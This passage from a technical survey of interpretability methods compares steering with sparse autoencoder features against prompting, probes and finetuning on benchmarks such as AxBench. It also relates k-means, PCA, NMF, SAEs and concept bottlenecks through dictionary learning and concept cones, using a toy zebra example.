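| Difference of means | Average with the concept − average without it | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 3 |
| SAE with two entries | The feature's decoder direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 3 |

The probe's direction fails for the same reason that it gave the wrong sign in TCAV.

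With an SAE, one can also clamp a feature, which means setting its strength to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount:

steered activations = activations + (target strength − current strength) × decoder direction

The effect of clamping a feature depends on how the SAE encodes the input. In the three-entry dictionary, the "grass" feature is at 0 for image C because "striped on grass" is active instead. Clamping "grass" to 1 therefore adds grass a second time and raises the score from 3 to 4. Clamping it to 0 to remove the grass has no effect, because it is already at 0.

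To correct a concept in a bottleneck, an expert replaces the model's predicted value for that concept with the true one. The change therefore usually has a natural scale, and one can calculate in advance from f, the second part of the model, how the answer will change. The other concept units keep their values. Such corrections can make predictions more accurate, as Koh and colleagues found for the knee X-rays. Steering, by contrast, usually aims to change how a model behaves, not to correct a concept value. It has no natural scale, and later layers may use the altered activations for many other purposes.

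### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early comparison of these methods. It tested two instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers by GPT-4o-mini that included the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model under test. About 72 more examples tested detection. Some were deliberately hard, using a related word in a sense that should not count.

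For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported scores on the other five.

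| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetunes a small change to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetunes a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
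| SAE feature that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting worked better than every other method, with a much larger lead on the bigger model. Difference of means beat the SAE feature in 59 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half.

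Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. An answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so an average of 0.098 means that at most one answer in ten avoided a zero. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering at all. I think the benchmark's most general finding is that one can predict little about the effect of adding a vector from its accuracy as a detector, since this doesn't depend on whether SAEs are good or bad.

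The detection task seems fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, probably because model-written texts about a concept tend to mention it by name. The low steering scores for SAEs may partly reflect bad labels, because the benchmark tests the SAE and its labels together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions favour individual words over more abstract ideas.

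### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Researchers usually describe a feature by the text that activates it, but this may differ from the text it makes the model produce. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promoted words for hair, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

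To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words (strictly, tokens) that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. They then amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at whichever listed word now ranks highest:

output score = rise in (1 − rank ÷ size of vocabulary) × probability

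This takes one or two runs of the model per feature and no labelled examples. High output scores appeared mostly in later layers, and features with high scores rarely responded to the words they promoted.

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
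| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 but only 21 per cent at layer 31, where most of the improvement was present before filtering. They suggest that the different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain this, which is a reason to distrust small differences on this benchmark.

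The filter also removes concepts whose features fail it, while the other methods were tested on all 500. The result shows that good steering features exist and that one can identify them with little compute, but not that an SAE can steer towards any given concept as well as ReFT-r1 can.

### Comparisons from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features did about as well as the published LoRA result but worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier than AxBench's.

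They also used Arad and colleagues' output score to select features, but leaving it out made only a modest difference, so good labels based on a feature's activity were nearly enough. This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' view that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its usefulness for steering. The disagreement may come from the choice of concepts, since a topic such as baseball is likely to appear in similar words in a model's input and output. Settling this would require applying both selection rules to the same concepts and counting the rejected ones as failures.

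Steering with many features at once may work better than steering with the single best one. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared sets of features with dense directions for steering broad behaviours such as positive sentiment. To build their steering vector, they multiply the decoder direction of each feature typical of the wanted behaviour by that feature's average strength and add the results. They then subtract the same sum for the unwanted behaviour. The resulting vector is similar to a difference of means with most of the features left out.

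| Success rate | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| Difference of means | 45% | 68% | 42% | 71% |
| Linear probe | 48% | 71% | 45% | 63% |
| Best set of SAE features | 67% | 85% | 51% | 75% |

The bottom row shows the best of eight ways to choose the features, which favors SAEs, but their lead on Llama is too large for this to explain. On a third task, which tested whether the model follows its prompt or its memory when they conflict, Gemma did no better with SAE features than with the difference of means. Liu and colleagues' own contribution is to add features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, because an SAE often splits one concept among several features. This usually raised the success rate by one to three points. They didn't compare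 any of the methods with prompting.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, using concepts from the same source as AxBench. Some recent methods beat prompting on AxBench's own measure, including A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. But no activation method made the concept more prominent than prompting did without causing more side effects.

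*Position* and Jørgensen and Hansen both attribute prompting's lead to developers training these models to follow instructions. Prompting is therefore a hard baseline to beat for someone who only wants a certain output. It is less relevant to a researcher who steers to test whether a feature causes what its label suggests.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether steering can add a concept to an answer, but safety work more often needs to suppress one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that success at one may not carry over to the other, and that suppression needs its own tests, starting from answers that show the behaviour. For example, the "grass" feature in the three-entry dictionary can add grass to image A but can't remove it from image C.

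### Side effects on fluency and on other concepts

In AxBench, stronger steering with any of the methods made answers less relevant to the instruction. Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, including those on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the other measures by an average of 12 per cent of their range.

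The table shows how three of the ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 2, changed for Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how much relevance fell when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
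| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Difference of means reduced fluency nearly as much as it strengthened the concept. Its effect on the concept was the same in other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled, so a test in English alone would have missed much of the harm. This comparison doesn't include SAE features or linear probes because Yang and colleagues left out methods whose overall gain was below 0.1.

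One remedy is to steer less often. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds an SAE direction at randomly chosen tokens instead of all of them and reports more fluent text for the same change in behaviour.

Side effects on other concepts are to be expected when directions overlap. To a first approximation, steering changes a later feature by:

change in the later feature ≈ α × (gradient of the later feature · steering direction)

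If a later unit in the toy model measured grass by the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), adding one unit of stripes would raise its reading by 0.6. Yang and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap between concepts in real models. Weak steering sometimes improved a measure unrelated to the concept, and steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering had simply damaged the model, the measure would probably have worsened in both directions.

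Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would cause side effects when steered. He added the directions of 300 SAE features in each of four language models, one at a time. For each feature, he measured how consistently it changed the output across contexts, and how many later features it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. He then predicted both measures from properties computable without steering, such as how closely the directions of neighbouring features crowd the feature's own.

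The predictions worked on features and texts he had held back, but better in some models than in others. In GPT-2 small, the features he predicted to be clean were more consistent and less disruptive than the ones he predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on disruption, while the benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial. The most useful predictor also differed from model to model, so anyone who wants to screen features this way first has to steer with a few hundred of them.

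## Are the three placements forms of one method, and can they be combined?

K-means clusters, matrix factors and SAE features all describe a layer's activations with a list of directions and an amount of each. In their comparison of k-means, PCA and NMF, Fel and colleagues show that all these methods solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning:

activations ≈ codes × dictionary

The dictionary has one row per concept, which gives the concept's direction. The codes have one row per input, which gives the amount of each concept. Every method looks for the codes and the dictionary with the smallest squared error, and the methods differ only in their constraints:

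| Method | Codes | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One entry is 1, the others are 0 | Any directions |
| PCA | Any numbers | Directions of length one, at right angles |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |
| SAE | Computed by an encoder, few non-zero entries | Any directions |
| Archetypal SAE | As for an SAE | Weighted averages of real activations |

The constraints determine what a "concept" is. In the toy layer, PCA first subtracts the average and then picks the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first runs from the image with neither concept to the image with both, and the second from grass to stripes. Image B, which shows only grass, has a code of −0.45 on the second direction, so PCA represents grass as a negative amount of "stripes rather than grass". NMF can't use negative amounts because it can only add parts together.

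Fel and colleagues mention two more drawbacks of PCA. It may miss a concept that every image shares, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because it looks for directions in which the images vary. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, even for a layer that never produces any. On ResNet50, 95 per cent of the k-means codes were zero, compared with 44 per cent for NMF and none for PCA.

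Fel and colleagues treat extracting concepts and scoring their importance as separate steps. TCAV scores belong to the second step, as do CRAFT's Sobol indices. A CAV can serve as a row of a dictionary, but the analyst gets it from labelled examples, and TCAV does not reconstruct the activations.

Fel and colleagues prove that, at the penultimate layer, which is followed only by a weighted sum, several importance scores are the best possible by three standard measures of faithfulness. One is occlusion, which measures how much the output changes when a concept is removed. But the proof assumes a fixed dictionary of concept directions, and the scores can change with the dictionary. For image C, occlusion gives stripes 2 and grass 1 when their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but 3.2 and −0.2 when the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

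### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, by Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, extends the argument to concept bottlenecks. A concept unit computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Rocchi and colleagues treat the weights as the concept's direction and the probability as its code. Probabilities can't be negative, and neither can the codes of an SAE or of NMF, so each of these methods defines a cone:

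concept cone = all sums of (non-negative amount × direction)

In two dimensions, the cone is a wedge. The wedge for stripes (1, 0) and grass (0.6, 0.8) contains all four toy images. The wedge for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is wider and contains the whole of the first wedge. A concept is recoverable from a dictionary if its direction lies in the dictionary's cone. Grass is recoverable from (1, 0) and (0, 1), as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Water, at (0, 1), isn't recoverable from stripes and grass, because that would take −0.75 of stripes, and a cone doesn't allow negative weights.

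On this account, a bottleneck and an SAE both select a cone. Training a bottleneck favours a cone that gives the right answers and matches the concept labels, while training an SAE favours one that reconstructs the activations with few features.

Concept whitening fits the first formula but not the second. In the toy layer, every image equals the average (0.8, 0.4) plus the stripes value times (0.5, 0) plus the grass value times (0.3, 0.4). But image B has a stripes value of −1, and when negative amounts are allowed, these two directions reach every point in the plane, so there is no wedge to compare. The same is true of PCA and of bottlenecks that pass on raw scores instead of probabilities.

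The account also leaves out a difference in how SAEs and bottlenecks use their directions. An SAE adds its directions together to rebuild the activations, while a bottleneck passes only the concept scores to its classifier and never adds up the weight vectors that produced them. Those weight vectors detect concepts, and as the two CAVs for grass showed, a vector that detects a concept well may point in a quite different direction from the one the concept adds to the activations.

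A perfect bottleneck for the toy layer has the weights (1, −0.75) for stripes and (0, 1.25) for grass, and a perfect SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both give the same amounts of stripes and grass for all four images, yet neither of the bottleneck's vectors lies in the SAE's cone. The methods do share a geometry, but a mismatch between their cones doesn't necessarily mean that they found different concepts.

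### Testing SAEs against a bottleneck's concepts

Rocchi and colleagues use bottlenecks as a partial check on SAEs. They ask whether an SAE at least recovers concepts that people expect to be there, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. The SAE may also have any number of other features.

For ImageNet, they trained a bottleneck with 3,545 concepts and a TopK SAE with 4,096 entries on the same layer of ResNet-50. About 20 entries were active per image. As a control, they used an SAE with random weights. They repeated the test on the bird photographs with 168 attributes. One of their measures, coverage, compares directions:

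coverage = squared lengths of the best approximations within the SAE's cone ÷ squared lengths of the bottleneck's directions

The fraction's numerator and denominator are both sums over all concepts, and the search for each approximation penalises large total amounts. Another measure, R², is the share of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores that a linear formula can predict from the SAE's feature strengths. The F1 score measures how well the 20 most active features match the 20 most active concepts on the same image.

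| | ImageNet, trained SAE | ImageNet, random SAE | Birds, trained SAE | Birds, random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The trained SAE scores higher on R² and F1, but the random one has far higher coverage. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread out to span a wide cone, while training concentrates the directions where the data lie. If the random cone fully contained the trained one, everything recoverable from the trained SAE would also be recoverable from the random one. In their test, the random SAE covered 51 per cent of the trained SAE's directions, while the trained SAE covered only 14 per cent of the random one's. This supports the explanation, although the containment is far from complete.

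Chance accounts for much of the random SAE's advantage. Wendel's theorem, a 1962 result in geometry, implies that 4,096 random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions have an even chance of spanning a cone that fills the whole space, in which case every concept would be recoverable. The penalty on large amounts presumably keeps the measured coverage below 1.

The difference between detecting and rebuilding may also lower the trained SAE's coverage. In the toy layer, the perfect SAE covers only 64 per cent of the perfect bottleneck, even though the two agree on every image.

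Larger dictionaries also raise coverage. For ImageNet and ResNet-50, coverage rose from 0.17 with twice as many entries as units to 0.71 with four times as many and 0.94 with eight times as many. Rocchi and colleagues recommend a factor of about two because they say coverage levels off beyond it, but in these figures it keeps rising. They also rate standard and JumpReLU SAEs highly, partly because both reached a coverage of 0.73 on the birds, which is less impressive given that the random SAE reached 0.65.

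R² is the better measure, but a high value doesn't mean that each concept has its own feature. Suppose there are 100 independent concepts, each present in half of the images, and 100 features. Each feature adds up all 100 concepts and counts a different one twice. Adding all the features together and dividing by 101 gives the number of concepts present, and subtracting this from any one feature leaves the concept it counted twice. R² is therefore 1. But the correlation between each feature and its concept is only 0.2, so nobody looking at a single feature would guess which concept it counts twice. Rocchi and colleagues prove that this correlation can get arbitrarily close to zero as the number of concepts grows.

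On the birds, R² is nearly the same for the trained SAE and the random one. R² reached exactly 1 with 8,192 entries, probably because there were more features than images in the fit, which lets a linear formula match any set of scores. ImageNet has enough images to avoid this problem. But in both datasets, every image of a class has the same labels, so R² partly measures how well the features identify the class.

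### Bottlenecks built on discovered features

An ordinary bottleneck may include concepts the network can't detect and leave out ones it relies on. Taking the concepts from an SAE avoids both problems. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues use the SAE they trained on CLIP's image features as the concept layer. They keep its features and names fixed and train only a sparse linear classifier for each new dataset, so every task uses the same concepts.

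With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this model was 72.9 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 for a linear classifier on the original features and 67.5 for a label-free bottleneck. Rao and colleagues also tested corrections on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In training, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a model could learn the background instead of the bird. Keeping only the concepts that described birds raised overall accuracy on mixed pictures from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5 to 71.3. Removing those concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8 per cent.

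The features' names depend on the vocabulary. Two features were both named "bridges" until the researchers added longer phrases, which correctly split them into "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively. An SAE's gaps also carry over to the bottleneck, so with the three-entry toy dictionary, correcting "grass" to 0 for image C would fail just as clamping it did.

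De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use the SAE only to suggest concepts. They regard a feature's name as a hypothesis about what the feature does, and train a new concept layer to match the name:

1. They train an SAE on a finished image classifier and drop features that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, names each feature from 10 images that activate it and 10 that don't. The researchers merge names that mean nearly the same thing.
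3. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept, half of which activate the feature. Of the other half, some are random and some closely resemble the activating ones.
4. The researchers train a concept layer on these labels, and then a sparse linear classifier on the concept scores.

The "stripes" feature in the three-entry toy dictionary misses image C, and the labelling step can repair this. A labeller who saw that image would mark its stripes as present, and the new unit would learn to respond to them. This works only if the sample includes images like C, which is a good reason to include close lookalikes.

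De Santis and colleagues compare the accuracy of bottlenecks whose explanations use the same number of concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to make up 95 per cent of the total contribution, counting from the largest. In the toy model, stripes contribute 2 to image C's score and grass contributes 1, so both are needed to reach 95 per cent. The table shows accuracy at an NCC of about five.

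| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, labelled without reference to the class | 69.1% | 64.6% | too expensive |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Rao and colleagues (better of two CLIP versions) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

Rao and colleagues' model does badly in this comparison, so its near-equal accuracy in their own tests must have relied on many small contributions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, though, because their method works only with CLIP, and the other methods used a classifier trained for each dataset.

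As another control, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words. In the original VLG-CBM, each concept is labelled only in images of the classes that concept belongs to. With random words, the model came close to the original network's accuracy on the birds while using one or two concepts per decision. A concept marked as present in only one class is practically a label for that class. The same kind of labelling made Shi and colleagues' correction test hard to interpret. Rocchi and colleagues also took their ImageNet concepts from VLG-CBM.

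De Santis and colleagues' model was more accurate than its random-word version when three to five concepts explained each decision. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate, so leakage remains and the meaning of the concepts affects accuracy only when explanations are short. The new units predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an average AUROC of 0.90 on the bird images. Because these labels are not ground truth, the score shows that the concepts are consistent and learnable, but not that the units learned them as intended. Naming and labelling the concepts cost about 16 US cents each, or roughly 420 dollars for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet.

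*Concepts from Representations* replaces the SAE's directions with CLIP text vectors. A language model first names the SAE's concepts and scores them for relevance. An algorithm then selects concepts one at a time, each time adding the one whose text vector most reduces the error in rebuilding the images. The method approximates each image as a weighted sum of a few of these vectors and trains a linear classifier on the sum. It discards the remainder, so unlike the residual path in a post hoc bottleneck, the remainder can't influence the answer.

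Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97 per cent, compared with 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier on the full CLIP features. Without any training on the datasets, it matched CLIP almost exactly (69.73 against 69.69 per cent). The sums therefore preserve nearly everything the classifier needs, but these results don't show that the phrases describe the images. As in other post hoc bottlenecks, enough independent vectors would preserve the information whatever their names, unless the number used per image is limited. Testing random phrases under the same limit would be a useful control. The suggested algorithm for finding the weights also allows negative weights, in which case the codes no longer define a cone.

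### Named concepts added to an SAE

The opposite combination starts with an SAE and adds the concepts it lacks. The SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues tested lacked many concepts related to ImageNet. It also had a match for only 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words, though many of those words don't describe anything visible.

CB-SAE scores each feature on how clearly it can be labeled and how well it steers the model, adds the two scores, and deletes the features with the lowest totals. The deletions make reconstruction worse, so the method adds a small concept layer with its own encoder and decoder, and trains it while the remaining features stay fixed. The training loss has one term for reconstruction, one for matching the user's concepts, and one for making the new units steer effectively.

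CB-SAE improved the average interpretability score by 32.1 per cent and the steering score by 14.5 per cent across vision-language models and an image generator. Part of this gain probably comes from pruning alone, since deleting the lowest-scoring features raises the average even if the new units do nothing. Comparing CB-SAE with an SAE that had only been pruned would separate the effect of pruning from that of the new units.

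The new units may also leak. They are trained to restore whatever the deleted features contributed, so a unit named "grass" can lower the loss by carrying other information, much like a unit in a jointly trained bottleneck. Adding a unit also doesn't remove the concept from the features that stay. If the "striped on grass" feature is kept, setting a new "grass" unit to 0 still leaves grass in the representation of image C. AlignSAE, a similar design for language models, keeps all the SAE's features and adds a loss that separates the named concepts from the other features. Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as concurrent work.

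### Probes on sparse codes

One can also train a linear probe on an SAE's codes instead of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this brought no average gain in detection across 113 tasks. However, it could fix a different problem in TCAV, where the classifier's weights may point in a different direction from what the concept adds to the activations.

With the two-entry toy dictionary, the codes for stripes and grass are (1, 0) for image A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (0, 0) for D. The widest-margin CAV for grass is now (0, 1) in the space of codes, which means "more grass and the same amount of stripes". Adding one unit of stripes raises the zebra score by 2 and one unit of grass raises it by 1, so the gradient is (2, 1):

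sensitivity to grass = 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

This is exactly the effect of grass. On the raw activations, the same kind of classifier gave −0.25 and the wrong TCAV score. The sign is correct even with the three-entry dictionary, because the CAV then points towards both "grass" and "striped on grass", and both raise the zebra score. A person can also see which features make up the CAV, and might find, for example, that a CAV for "CEO" consists mostly of suits and ties.

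The correction depends on how good the dictionary is. If the SAE had learned (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the codes would equal the raw activations, and grass would again appear to count against a zebra. Concepts that always occur together in the examples also stay mixed, because their features would separate the two sets of images equally well. The probe can't use anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

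### When human concepts and learned ones conflict

The concepts people use can conflict with the ones a model has learned, a problem sometimes called concept frustration. Every combination of the placements has to deal with this conflict. CB-SAE uses the user's list to fill gaps in the SAE's concepts, while Rao and colleagues accept whatever concepts the SAE has found.

Sometimes the problem is the concept list. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which didn't occur in the data. A unit trained on such a concept has to learn something else. In other cases the problem is the SAE's dictionary. Rocchi and colleagues argue that we should doubt the whole dictionary if none of its features resembles anything recognisable.

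Choosing between two descriptions is harder when both fit, as with people's two concepts for the toy images and the three entries of the larger SAE. Each description can be computed exactly from the other, so R² is 1 and can't show which is better, but how the model uses the activations can. The effects of stripes and grass on the zebra score add up, so people's two concepts are enough to describe it.

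Now suppose a later unit subtracts 1 from the first unit and sets negative results to zero. It outputs 0.6 for image C and 0 for the other three images. No weighted sum of stripes and grass can reproduce this, because neither concept has an effect on its own. For this unit, "striped on grass" is the better concept, and a bottleneck with a linear classifier would need to add it to its list of concepts. People's concepts can therefore be better for one output of a layer and the SAE's for another output of the same layer.

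People can also change their own concepts to fit a model's. De Santis and colleagues cite Schut and others, who extracted concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.
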